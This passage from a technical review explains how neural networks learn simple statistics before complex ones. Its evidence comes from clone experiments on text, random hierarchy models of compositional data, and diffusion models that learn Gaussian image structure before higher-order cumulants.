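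The factor $a_k$ is a second reason the network learns correlations in this order. The first layer can learn only after the last layer has gained some weight, which normally comes from pairwise correlations. When there are none, as with the three coins, both layers start near zero and each grows only in proportion to a product of two small weights, so learning takes much longer. Pairwise correlations therefore help the network learn third-order ones, much as correlated latent variables did in Bardone and Goldt's model.

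The calculation assumes real-valued tokens and a squared-error loss, so it cannot predict how long each stage lasts for text. The experiment with ten tokens is closer to language, but its factored networks are much simpler than ordinary transformers.

### Clones of real text

For real text, Rende and colleagues tested ordinary transformers on data generated by factored networks. They trained factored networks of different depths on a corpus, then sampled a clone of the corpus from each network.

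Sampling from a masked-word model is harder than sampling from a next-token model, which can generate text from left to right. A masked-word model provides only each token's probability given all the others, and these probabilities can contradict one another. For example, if a model predicts that the first of two tokens always equals the second, but that the second always differs from the first, no distribution over pairs satisfies both predictions.

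Rende and colleagues used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which tolerates such conflicts. It defines the distribution by an overall score for each text rather than by the separate probabilities. Starting from a real text, the algorithm masks one token, draws a replacement from the network, and accepts or rejects it by a rule based on the scores. The researchers began with 620 passages of 128 tokens from TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and went through each passage 20 times. The two-layer network turned one story into phrases such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

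They then trained a transformer with four attention layers, similar to the masked-word model BERT, on real text and tested it on the clones. The first corpus was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The losses on all the clones were close until about epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The loss levelled off at around epoch 60 on clones with only low-order interactions, but continued to fall on the clone with high-order interactions.

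On TinyStories, the losses on the different clones stayed together until about step 6,000, even though they had begun to drop quickly by then. Afterwards they separated:

| Network that generated the clone | Highest order of interaction | Loss of the transformer on the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Two factored layers | 3 | Little change after 10,000 steps |
| Four factored layers | 9 | Little change after 30,000 steps |
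| Six factored layers | 33 | Still falling at 100,000 steps |
| BERT-like transformer | No set limit | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

A two-layer GPT-Neo model trained on next-token prediction gave a similar result. Its loss on low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps, while its loss on high-order clones fell throughout training. Its learning curve had no plateaus, so the stages were visible only in the losses on the clones.

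These experiments distinguish more orders than the image experiments could, but the labels 3, 9 and 33 are not exact. To make training more stable, Rende and colleagues added layer normalisation to the networks that generated the clones. This step divides values by their standard deviation, which is not a polynomial operation, so the limit of $2^{n-1} + 1$ no longer strictly holds. The researchers also name sampling as the method's main weakness, because the clones may retain traces of the original passages. The losses were very similar after 20 and 70 rounds of sampling, which suggests that such traces had little effect.

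The transformer's loss on a low-order clone may level off because the model has learned everything predictable in the clone, or because it has moved on to patterns that the clone lacks. Knowing the lowest possible loss on each clone would help to decide between these explanations, as it did in the four-body task. Both imply that low-order interactions stopped driving improvement before high-order ones did.

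### Is n-gram order a fair counterpart of cumulant order?

The comparison still holds when word order matters, because each variable belongs to a position. In the table of apples and pears, "apple pear" and "pear apple" are different second moments, with values of 0.1 and 0.2.

A more serious problem is that the Pythia experiment by Belrose and colleagues tests only a small part of the second-order statistics. Its bigram text matches the pairwise frequencies of real text for adjacent tokens, but two tokens in a sequence of 2,049 can be up to 2,048 places apart. At greater distances, the frequencies are those that a chain of bigrams produces, which need not match real text. A Gaussian clone of a photograph, by contrast, can match the covariance of every pair of pixels.

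Increasing n-gram order increases both the number of tokens in a combination and the distance it spans. A model that moves from bigram to 5-gram statistics may therefore be learning to combine more tokens or just to look further back. Experiments with artificial grammars can separate these possibilities better than experiments with natural text.

Pairs of words that are far apart may matter early in training. In Michaelov and colleagues' regressions, the similarity between a word and its context gained weight at the same time as unigram probability, and before 5-gram probability. They measured similarity with word embeddings, which other networks had learned from words that occur near each other. A model could pick up this similarity from pairs of related words anywhere in the context, without learning any long phrase. This result fits a bias towards low-order statistics better than a strict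 progression from shorter to longer n-grams.

The interactions in the clones of Rende and colleagues are a closer counterpart, because they can link any positions in a passage. Among all distributions with given pairwise frequencies, the least predictable one has only one-body and two-body terms in its exponent. The Gaussian, with its quadratic exponent, is the same construction for real numbers. With a finite vocabulary, the exponent can also stop exactly at the third order, which is impossible for unbounded real variables because a cubic exponent would grow without limit in some direction. Text drawn from such a distribution still has nonzero higher cumulants, since even independently drawn tokens have them, just as coin flips do. The factored networks share one set of token scores across all pairs of positions, so they cannot match every pairwise frequency exactly.

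Frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation for the order of learning in text than in images. Every photograph contributes to the estimate of every pixel covariance and every third cumulant. But a five-word phrase is at most as common as its rarest word, so a network sees examples of long n-grams less often. It could learn short n-grams first for that reason alone.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) provides some evidence that frequency matters. It finds that models learning to compare things such as the areas of two countries go through an early phase in which they follow a heuristic based on how often the names occur. Controlled experiments trace this phase to the uneven frequencies of names in text, where a few are very common and most are rare. The study also follows four OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but the smaller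 ones did not learn the task reliably. Comparing countries differs from predicting n-grams, so these results make frequency a plausible contributor to the n-gram stages but do not show that it causes them. None of the n-gram experiments on natural text held frequency constant while varying n-gram order.

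## Data with nested levels: learning a hierarchy step by step, 2023 to 2026

A sentence consists of phrases, which consist of words. Similarly, a photograph of a dog shows a head and a body, and the head has ears and eyes. In experiments on artificial data with this nested structure, networks often learn the rules for small parts before the rules for combining them into larger ones. This is a second sense in which learning proceeds from simple to complex. The order here depends on a rule's level in the hierarchy, while in the distributional simplicity bias it depends on the number of variables in a statistic.

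### A two-level example

As an example, suppose there are two classes of four-letter strings. Each class expands into a pair of hidden symbols, and each hidden symbol expands into a pair of letters. Every symbol has two equally likely expansions.

| Symbol | Expands into |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | PQ or QP |
| Class 2 | PR or RQ |
| P | ab or ca |
| Q | bc or aa |
| R | cb or ba |

An example of class 1 might start as PQ. If P becomes "ab" and Q becomes "aa", the resulting string is "abaa". The rules allow 16 strings, eight in each class. The network receives the strings and their classes but not the hidden symbols.

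Pairs of letters that come from the same hidden symbol are called synonyms, because swapping them never changes the class. A network can find synonyms by counting how often each pair appears in each class. Half of the strings that begin with "ab" belong to class 1, as do half of those that begin with "ca". All strings that begin with "bc" or "aa" belong to class 1, and none that begin with "cb" or "ba" do. The six pairs therefore fall into three groups, which correspond to P, Q and R. Counting pairs at the end of the strings gives the same groups. A network that responds identically to synonyms has to learn only four combinations of hidden symbols instead of 16 strings.

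### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, turned this kind of example into a general model with five parameters:

- $n_c$, the number of classes (2 in the example)
- $L$, the number of levels of rules (2)
- $s$, the number of parts in each expansion (2)
- $m$, the number of synonyms, or alternative expansions of a symbol (2)
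- $v$, the number of different symbols at each level (3)

The model's rules are drawn at random and then stay fixed. No two symbols share an expansion, so a string determines all the hidden symbols above it. Each string has $d = s^L$ visible symbols, and the rules can generate $n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$ different strings.

To find synonyms, a network needs enough examples to tell real differences between classes from chance. Consider a group of $s$ neighbouring visible symbols, called a tuple. Within one class, $L$ successive choices among $m$ expansions determine the tuple at a given position. There are $m^L$ such routes and $mv$ possible tuples, so an average of $m^L/(mv)$ routes lead to each tuple. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies between classes by roughly its square root, which gives a relative difference of

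$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

Among $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ combine a given tuple with a given class. The relative error of the count is therefore

$$\text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The signal and the noise are equal when $P = n_c m^L$. With $n_c = m = v = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, this is 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible strings. Each combination of tuple and class then appears about eight times, and the signal and noise are both about 35%.

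Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with $L + 1$ layers and found that the test error fell to a tenth of the chance level with about $n_c m^L$ training examples. Two-layer fully connected networks needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of strings. Deep networks also did badly if their weights barely changed during training.

A calculation of one gradient step links counting to training. For a two-layer network that sees a single tuple $\mu$, the step changes the response to $\mu$ by an amount that depends on the data only through

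$$N(\mu;\alpha) - \frac{N(\mu)}{n_c},$$

where $N(\mu;\alpha)$ is the number of training examples with that tuple and class $\alpha$, and $N(\mu)$ is the number in all classes. Synonyms have the same expected counts, so with enough data the network responds to them alike after one step.

As a control, Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that make every tuple equally common in all classes, at every level. Deep convolutional networks then stayed close to chance accuracy even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, particularly when $v$ was above 2. The data were still hierarchical, but learning could not start from low-level correlations with the class because there were none.

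In the standard version of this classification task, the networks became insensitive to synonyms at all levels at about the same number of training examples, rather than one level at a time. This follows from the signal-to-noise argument. The lowest-level tuples are furthest from the class label and have the weakest correlation with it. Once a network has grouped them, the next level needs only about $n_c m^{L-1}$ examples, which the training set already contains.

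### More data reveals longer correlations

Networks do learn the levels separately when the data have no labels. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string from the symbols before it.

Two visible symbols are correlated because they descend from a common hidden symbol. The further up the tree that common ancestor is, the weaker the correlation. For an ancestor at level $\ell$, counting from the bottom, the typical covariance between their one-hot variables is

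$$C_\ell \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 - m/v^{s-1}}{v^3\, m^{2\ell-1}}}.$$

An estimate from $P$ examples has an error of about $1/(v\sqrt{P})$, so the correlation becomes measurable at

$$P_\ell \approx \frac{v\, m^{2\ell-1}}{1 - m/v^{s-1}}.$$

When a network can measure how pairs of symbols correlate with the last symbol, it can group the pairs that have the same correlations, just as in the classification example. Each group corresponds to a hidden symbol. Cagnetta and Wyart also calculated how many candidates for the last symbol remain, on average, when the network knows a given stretch of context. Their formulas give these values for $v = 32$, $m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$:

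| Preceding symbols used | Level of the common ancestor | Examples needed | Average number of candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 341 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 21,800 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

A model that counted whole eight-symbol strings would need to see all 67 million of them. Transformers needed far fewer. As the training set grew, their test loss fell in steps, at roughly the predicted sizes and to roughly the predicted values. In convolutional networks, internal representations stopped changing when synonyms were swapped at about the same training-set sizes.

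These stages appear as the amount of training data increases. Each point on the curves comes from a separate network trained on a different amount of data, so the steps do not show what happens during a single training run.

### The order within one training run

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual transformers during training. The data were strings of 16 symbols from a vocabulary of four, generated by trees with four levels and two branches at each node. Unlike in the random hierarchy model, some expansions are more likely than others, and the same rules apply at every level.

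They built a series of clones by filtering the hierarchy. For each $k$ from 0 to 4, they drew the $2^k$ symbols that lie $k$ steps below the root independently of one another, given the root, with the same probabilities each has in the full tree. These symbols then expand as usual. The filtered strings therefore have the correct correlations within blocks of $2^{4-k}$ visible symbols, but the blocks are related only through the root. The blocks range from single symbols at $k = 4$ to the whole string at $k = 0$, where the tree is complete.

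For every version, an algorithm called belief propagation calculates the exact probability of any missing symbol from the visible ones. It passes probabilities up the tree and back down. If $\nu_l(b)$ and $\nu_r(c)$ are the probabilities passed up from the left and right children of a node, the node's own symbol $a$ receives

$$\nu(a) \propto \sum_{b,c} M_{abc}\,\nu_l(b)\,\nu_r(c),$$

where $M_{abc}$ is the probability that $a$ expands into $b$ and $c$. Running the algorithm with the rules of a filtered tree gives the predictions of an ideal observer who believes that the longer correlations don't exist.

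Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained one transformer to name the root of complete, unfiltered strings and another to fill in a masked symbol. In both tasks, the transformer's probabilities were at first closest to the predictions of belief propagation for $k = 4$. They then moved towards the predictions for $k = 3$, 2, 1 and 0. The sequence was clearer in the masked-symbol task, though that task took about 1,000 passes through the data, compared with about 10 for naming the root.

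Late in training, the transformers became less accurate on heavily filtered strings, as image classifiers did on the artificial images of Belrose and colleagues. The cause is clearer for the transformers. Their final accuracy matched that of belief propagation that wrongly assumes a full tree, so they lost accuracy by using correlations that the filtered strings lack.

A network can learn the levels in order during training even when higher levels don't need more data. Each transformer trained on a fixed dataset that was large enough for every level from the start, so sampling noise cannot be the whole reason for the order. Weak correlations probably also produce small gradients, which would delay the upper levels just as weak modes lag behind strong ones in deep linear networks. The contrast is sharpest in classification, where Cagnetta and colleagues found that all levels need the same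 amount of data, while Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that the levels appear in order over time. However, the two groups used different rules and different networks.

### Generating whole strings

A diffusion model generates complete strings, which an experimenter can check directly against the rules. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained such models on the random hierarchy model and generated 1,024 strings from each. As the training set grew, the strings first obeyed the lowest-level rules, then those at each higher level in turn. At intermediate sizes, neighbouring symbols were consistent with each other but the string as a whole broke the rules. The order was the same in online learning.

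Their theory gives a lower cost for the upper levels than that of Cagnetta and Wyart. From the second level up, it predicts

$$P_\ell \approx \frac{v\, m^{\ell+1}}{1 - m/v^{s-1}},$$

so each further level multiplies the cost by $m$ instead of $m^2$. The saving comes from using what the network has already learned. After grouping the lower-level synonyms, it can correlate a visible symbol with hidden symbols directly, and these correlations are stronger than those with the visible symbols further down. For $v = 32$ and $m = 8$, the third level would cost about 175,000 examples instead of 1.4 million.

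Favero and colleagues varied $m$ for diffusion models only in trees with two levels, where the two formulas agree. For three levels, they confirmed the dependence on $m$ with a clustering algorithm. Within one tree, the diffusion model's accuracy at successive levels also fitted their formula. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that 20,000 examples are enough for a diffusion model to generalise with $L = 4$, $v = 6$, $m = 4$ and $s = 2$, although the rules allow 6.44 billion strings. That number is closer to the prediction of Favero and colleagues, about 18,000, than to that of Cagnetta and Wyart, about 295,000. The comparison is rough, because both formulas assume that $v$ and $m$ are large and that all expansions are equally likely.

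*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) predicts that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers on hierarchical data, because applying the same filters at every position gives them access to stronger correlations. Its experiments confirm the prediction.

All these sample sizes rest on the assumption that networks learn a rule once there is enough data to detect the relevant correlation. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that they have no proof of this for deep networks trained by gradient descent. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) address the missing proof for classification in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They first prove that training succeeds for a single layer, then chain the single-layer results into a guarantee for a deep network.

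### Level in the tree and order of the statistic

Higher levels often involve higher-order statistics. When $s = 2$, the lowest rules determine which pairs of visible symbols can occur. Finding the hidden symbols above those pairs requires correlating a visible symbol with a neighbouring pair, which involves three symbols. At the next level, the pair consists of hidden symbols that each cover two visible ones, so the statistic involves five visible symbols, and at the level after that it involves nine. The orders 2, 3, 5 and 9 are also the highest that Rende and colleagues' factored attention networks can capture with one, two, three and four layers.

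The two orders can also conflict. In the example with $v = 32$ and $m = 8$, detecting the third-order relation between a symbol and a neighbouring pair takes about 22,000 examples, while detecting the pairwise correlation between two symbols on opposite sides of the tree takes 1.4 million. The theory therefore predicts that a network learns the nearby third-order relation before the distant pairwise correlation, although a network that learned strictly by order would do the opposite.

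The clones differ in the same way. Unlike a Gaussian clone, a filtered tree keeps correlations of every order within a block (up to the eighth when $k = 1$) but removes all correlations between blocks, even pairwise ones, except those due to the root.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* lists Favero and colleagues and Garnier-Brun and colleagues among the evidence that networks use pairwise statistics before higher-order ones, but those two groups' experiments are better evidence that networks use short-range correlations before long-range ones. Cagnetta and Wyart distinguish between these two sequences, and describe the result of Rende and colleagues on interactions between many tokens as another form of hierarchical bias. Both sequences might follow from a more general tendency to learn the most easily detectable correlations first, but no experiment described here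 varied the range of correlations independently of their order.

### Do text and photographs have such trees?

Cagnetta and Wyart tested their account on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, treating each character as a token. In Shakespeare, the correlation between two characters falls with their distance $t$ roughly as $t^{-1.4}$. The sampling error falls with the number of examples $P$ as $P^{-1/2}$, so the number needed to measure correlations up to distance $t$ should grow as $t^{2.8}$. Doubling the useful context would then take about seven times as much text. The test losses of transformers with different context lengths levelled off as this rule predicts, and Wikipedia gave a similar result.

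Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. For about the first 70 million tokens of training, its output had no measurable correlations between tokens. With further training, correlations appeared at longer and longer distances. At one billion tokens, the model put words together correctly over short stretches but did not produce coherent sentences.

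Neither result requires the text to have a tree structure, because short-range correlations would become detectable first in any text whose correlations weaken with distance. Both studies measured correlations between pairs of tokens, so they cannot show when the models began to use higher-order statistics.

Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images and compared generated and real images using the layers of a separate, pretrained ResNet18. The difference settled first in the early layers, which respond to small local features, and later in the deeper ones. Deeper layers both cover larger areas and combine more pixels non-linearly, so this measure does not separate the distance over which pixels are correlated from the order of the correlations. In the generated images, textures appeared first, then broad areas of colour with vague shapes, and only then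 object-like parts. Broad areas of colour depend largely on pairwise correlations over long distances, so their early appearance fits learning in order of cumulants better than a strict progression from local to global.

The independent evidence for a hierarchy is stronger in language, because context-free rules, which expand a symbol without regard to its surroundings, describe most of the syntax of natural languages. But real sentences vary in tree shape, some expansions are more likely than others, and the same phrase can have several meanings. Cagnetta and Wyart also cite studies in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical rule, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one.

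Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that learning CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, should require between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. To get this range, they assumed, rather than measured, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature. They also proposed a more specific test for language models. If the theory carries over to real text, the models should become insensitive to swapping synonyms once there is enough training data to measure the correlations that identify those synonyms.

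## Diffusion models: pairwise correlations first, 2024 to 2026

Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step. They need no labels, and they have to learn the whole data distribution instead of the differences between classes. Favero and colleagues found that these models learn short-range rules before long-range ones. On photographs, diffusion models also use means and covariances before higher-order statistics. In this early stage, a diffusion model behaves much like a linear function, so theory can describe its learning in detail.

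### Adding noise and removing it

Take a clean image $x_0$ and add Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to every pixel, which gives $x = x_0 + \sigma z$. A network called the denoiser receives $x$ and $\sigma$ and returns an estimate $D(x)$ of the clean image. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(x_0 + \sigma z) - x_0\|^2$$

over many noise levels. The best possible estimate is $\mathbb{E}[x_0\,|\,x]$, the average of all clean images that could have produced $x$, weighted by their probabilities. When the noise is strong, many different images could have produced $x$, and their average is blurry.

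To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at a large $\sigma$ and lowers $\sigma$ gradually. At each step the image moves a little towards the current estimate:

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = -\frac{D(x) - x}{\sigma}.$$

Researchers often describe the same task as learning the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. The score points in the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. By Tweedie's formula, it equals $(D(x) - x)/\sigma^2$, where $D$ is the best denoiser. A network therefore has to learn the same information whether it predicts the clean image, the noise or the score.

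### Why Gaussian data need only a linear denoiser

Suppose that $x_0$ is a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance $\lambda$. Once the noisy value $x$ is known, the log-probability of each possible clean value is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{x_0^2}{2\lambda} - \frac{(x - x_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This is quadratic in $x_0$, so the clean value is still Gaussian and its mean lies at the peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

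$$D(x) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}\,x.$$

For an image with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the same rule applies along each principal direction, meaning each eigenvector of $\Sigma$:

$$D(x) = \mu + \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(x - \mu).$$

The denoiser keeps directions in which the data's variance is well above that of the noise and suppresses the rest. It is linear apart from a constant shift and depends only on the data's mean and covariance.

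The same formula gives the best linear denoiser for any data, Gaussian or not. Wang and Pehlevan (2025) derive this in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* from the denoiser's squared error, which does not depend on higher-order statistics of the data. The same is true of the deep linear networks studied by Saxe and colleagues. A linear denoiser therefore has exactly the same loss on photographs as on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance.

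The images a linear denoiser generates are Gaussian too. Along a direction in which the data have variance $\lambda$, the equation for $dx/d\sigma$ has the solution $x \propto \sqrt{\lambda + \sigma^2}$, so the standard deviation shrinks to $\sqrt{\lambda}$ as the noise disappears. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) concludes that a linear denoiser generates the same distribution from any two datasets with the same mean and covariance, however different the datasets look.

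For non-Gaussian data, how far a linear denoiser falls short of the best one depends on the noise level. If $x_0$ is a fair coin with values $\pm 1$, the best denoiser is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$, while the best linear one is $x/(1 + \sigma^2)$. At $\sigma = 3$ and $x = 3$, they return 0.32 and 0.30, respectively. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and $x = 0.5$, they return 0.96 and 0.40. Strong noise obscures that the coin has only two values. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) proves that when the noise is large, the ideal denoiser for any data distribution is close to the linear one determined by the data's mean and covariance.

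### Are trained denoisers linear?

Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, found that diffusion models' denoisers become more linear as the models move from memorising their training images to generalising. The linear models they trained to imitate these denoisers were close to the best denoisers for a Gaussian distribution.

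Some of this linearity is unavoidable, because even a perfect denoiser for photographs is nearly linear at high noise, so evidence for a bias towards Gaussian solutions has to come from lower noise levels. Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, therefore compared U-nets to a linear denoiser separately at each noise level and along each principal direction of CIFAR-10. U-nets are convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again, with shortcuts between matching stages.

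As the number of training images grew, the U-nets came closer to the linear denoiser for most noise levels and directions. But they moved further from it at low noise along the directions of highest variance, where Merger and Goldt expect the non-Gaussian structure of photographs (the higher cumulants) to matter most.

### High-variance directions first, in some networks

Wang and Pehlevan solved the training of a linear denoiser. Along a direction of variance $\lambda$ it has a single weight $w$, and for data with mean zero, gradient flow with learning rate $\eta$ gives

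$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = -2\eta\left[(\lambda + \sigma^2)\,w - \lambda\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the training time. The weight approaches its best value $\lambda/(\lambda + \sigma^2)$ at the rate $2\eta(\lambda + \sigma^2)$. At high noise, all directions learn at nearly the same rate. At low noise, the rate is close to $2\eta\lambda$, and directions of high variance come first, as in other single-layer linear networks.

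Generation passes through every noise level, but a direction gets its final variance mainly at levels where $\sigma^2$ is comparable to $\lambda$ or smaller. At higher levels its weight should be near zero anyway. The training time needed for generated images to have the right variance along a direction is therefore roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. In face photographs, the directions of highest variance are broad shapes and those of low variance are fine textures. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain why models whose training is stopped early get details such as finger joints wrong.

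They tested the prediction by generating images throughout training and measuring when the variance along each direction was about halfway to its final value on a logarithmic scale. Linear theory predicts that this time is proportional to $\lambda^{-a}$, with $a \approx 1$.

| Network | Training data | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gaussian, 256 variables | 1.08 |
| Fully connected | Faces, directions with rising variance | 0.48 |
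| Fully connected | Faces, directions with falling variance | 0.35 |
| Convolutional U-net | Faces | About 0 |

For the fully connected network trained on faces, an exponent of 0.48 means that a direction with a tenth of the variance takes three times as long to learn, rather than ten times. In the convolutional U-net, variance rose together in all the directions where it had to rise. Its early samples contained patches consistent with their surroundings but no outline of a face. Networks with four channels (filters per layer) learned high-variance directions first, while networks with 128 learned nearly all directions at once.

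This is consistent with the distributional simplicity bias, because all the directions belong to the covariance. Early in training, the U-net's denoiser still resembled a linear filter acting on small neighbourhoods, and a linear filter cannot use higher cumulants. Wang and Pehlevan call the ordering by variance a spectral bias, although the term usually refers to learning slowly varying functions first. Biderman and colleagues warn that spectral bias in the usual sense and the distributional simplicity bias are not straightforward generalisations of each other. The ordering by variance is also separate from the distributional simplicity bias, since the U-net had a Gaussian stage without it.

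### Linear diffusion models with few images

Wang and Pehlevan assume that the true mean and covariance are available. In practice, a model has only $N$ training images, so its linear denoiser learns their sample covariance instead. Merger and Goldt worked out how this affects generalisation.

If $N$ is smaller than the number of pixels $d$, the training images do not vary along some directions, and the denoiser treats any variation along them as noise. Suppose new images have variance 0.1 along such a direction and the noise has variance 0.01. Because the denoiser counts the image's own variation as noise, its squared error in predicting the noise, in units of the noise variance, is $0.1/0.01 = 10$. Always predicting zero noise would give an error of 1.

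This affects photographs less than data with equal variance in every direction. The variance of photographs falls steeply from one principal direction to the next, so the missing directions carry little of it. Stopping training early also helps, because the denoiser learns the directions with the smallest sample variance last, and those directions cause most of the overfitting.

Merger and Goldt used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the generated distribution is from the true one. For Gaussian data and weak regularisation, once $N$ is larger than $d$, the divergence is about $d/(4N)$ per dimension, whatever the covariance. For 1,024 pixels and 50,000 images, that is about 0.005. The number of images needed to learn pairwise statistics well is therefore proportional to the number of pixels.

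### A U-net on photographs and on Gaussian clones

None of these analyses shows when a network begins to use higher cumulants. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), Bardone, Merger and Goldt trained a U-net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and measured its loss throughout training on three test sets, which contained real images, Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and Gaussian images with only the same mean. Each Gaussian test set used a single Gaussian for the whole dataset rather than one per class, since a denoiser does not use classes.

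At first the loss was the same on the real images and both clones. The loss on the clone that matched only the mean then stopped improving, while the losses on the real images and the clone that also matched the covariance kept falling together until about step 1,000. After that, the U-net did better on the real images, so it had begun to use their higher-order statistics. With 100 images per step, this Gaussian stage lasted for about 100,000 images, or two passes through the training set.

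The result was similar for 100,000 CelebA photographs of faces, reduced to 80 by 80 greyscale pixels, although the curves were noisier. The experiments averaged over only three training runs for CIFAR-10 and two for CelebA.

Equal losses are good evidence here because a linear denoiser must have the same loss on real images and on the clone. A non-linear denoiser could have equal losses by coincidence, but is unlikely to do so for hundreds of steps. Bardone, Merger and Goldt found the same order of learning when they measured the loss at a single noise level. The agreement at high noise, where even the ideal denoiser is nearly linear, therefore doesn't explain the result by itself.

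### A denoiser with one neuron

To explain the order, Bardone, Merger and Goldt studied a single neuron on data from the mixed cumulant model, in which one direction $u$ stands out in the covariance and another, $v$, only in the higher cumulants. They used noise of the form

$$x = e^{-t}x_0 + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2t}}\;z,$$

which keeps the variance at 1 along every direction where the clean data have variance 1. The neuron estimates the score as

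$$S(x) = -x - \varphi(w \cdot x)\,w,$$

where $\varphi$ is an activation function and $w$ the list of trainable weights. The first term is the exact score of standard Gaussian noise, and the second is a correction along one direction.

Consider data with only the direction $v$, along which the clean value is $+1$ or $-1$. The true score is then $-x + c(v \cdot x)\,v$, with

$$c(s) = \frac{e^{-t}}{\Delta}\left[\tanh\left(\frac{e^{-t}s}{\Delta}\right) - e^{-t}s\right], \qquad \Delta = 1 - e^{-2t}.$$

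The neuron would match it exactly with $w = v$ and $\varphi = -c$. Up to a constant, the training loss is half the average squared distance between the estimated and the true score. Multiplying out gives

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \text{const} + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(w \cdot x)^2] + (w \cdot v)\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(w \cdot x)\,c(v \cdot x)].$$

The middle term raises the loss for any correction, and the last term lowers it if the correction has the right direction and shape.

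### The diffusion information exponent

We now rescale $w$ to length 1 after every step and write $\alpha = w \cdot v$ for its overlap with the hidden direction. The clean data have the same mean, variance and third cumulant as standard Gaussian noise, so the loss depends on $\alpha$ only through $\alpha^4$ and higher powers. The loss is therefore almost flat at a random starting point, as in the classification task.

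Bardone, Merger and Goldt call the decisive power the diffusion information exponent $k^*$, after the information exponent for other online learning problems. To define it, they write the gradient for one example, up to its sign and the rescaling, as $x\,F(w \cdot x)$ with

$$F(s) = \varphi''(s) - \varphi'(s)\varphi(s) - \varphi(s) - s\,\varphi'(s).$$

The exponent is the smallest $k \ge 1$ for which the $k$-th Hermite coefficient of the noisy data's likelihood ratio and the $(k-1)$-th Hermite coefficient of $F$ are both non-zero. The orders differ by one because the gradient contains an extra factor of $x$. A statistic can therefore determine the exponent only if it is present in the data and the combination of activation function and squared error is sensitive to it.

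Adding noise leaves the exponent unchanged but weakens high-order cumulants more than low-order ones. It multiplies the excess variance along $u$ by $e^{-2t}$ and each cumulant of order $k > 2$ by $e^{-kt}$. At $t = 1$, about 14% of the excess variance remains, but less than 2% of the fourth cumulant does.

The diffusion information exponent determines how many examples are needed in the same way as the original information exponent. For the mixed cumulant model, Bardone, Merger and Goldt proved the numbers of examples in this table, which leaves out constants. The last column uses the 1,024 pixels of a greyscale CIFAR-10 image.

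| Direction to find | Examples | For $d = 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u$, visible in the covariance | about $d \log^2 d$ | 49,000 |
| $v$, with independent latent variables | at least $d^3$ | 1.1 billion |
| $v$, with positively correlated latent variables | about $d \log^2 d$ | 49,000 |

These costs match those that Bardone and Goldt found for classification, and similar conditions on the learning rate and the initial overlaps apply.

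The U-net left its Gaussian stage after about 100,000 images, far fewer than $d^3$. Even $d^2$ examples, which the best efficient methods appear to need, would be about a million. Assuming correlated latent variables brings the theory much closer to the experiment, but the numerical match is weak evidence for the theory. The U-net is convolutional, and Bardone, Merger and Goldt trained it with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. Their theory covers one neuron trained with plain online SGD, and they say that the time scales should not agree exactly. They also did not measure correlations between latent variables in photographs.

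*Denoising Is Stein* (Rui Wang, 2026) adds a reason why the stages follow each other. If a model already contains the best Gaussian denoiser and has to learn only the remainder, means and covariances give no further signal for learning, because the Gaussian part accounts for all of them. For a symmetric two-component mixture whose structure is visible in the covariance, the lowest order that gives a useful signal then rises from two to four. A network that has learned the Gaussian part has a similar remainder left to learn.

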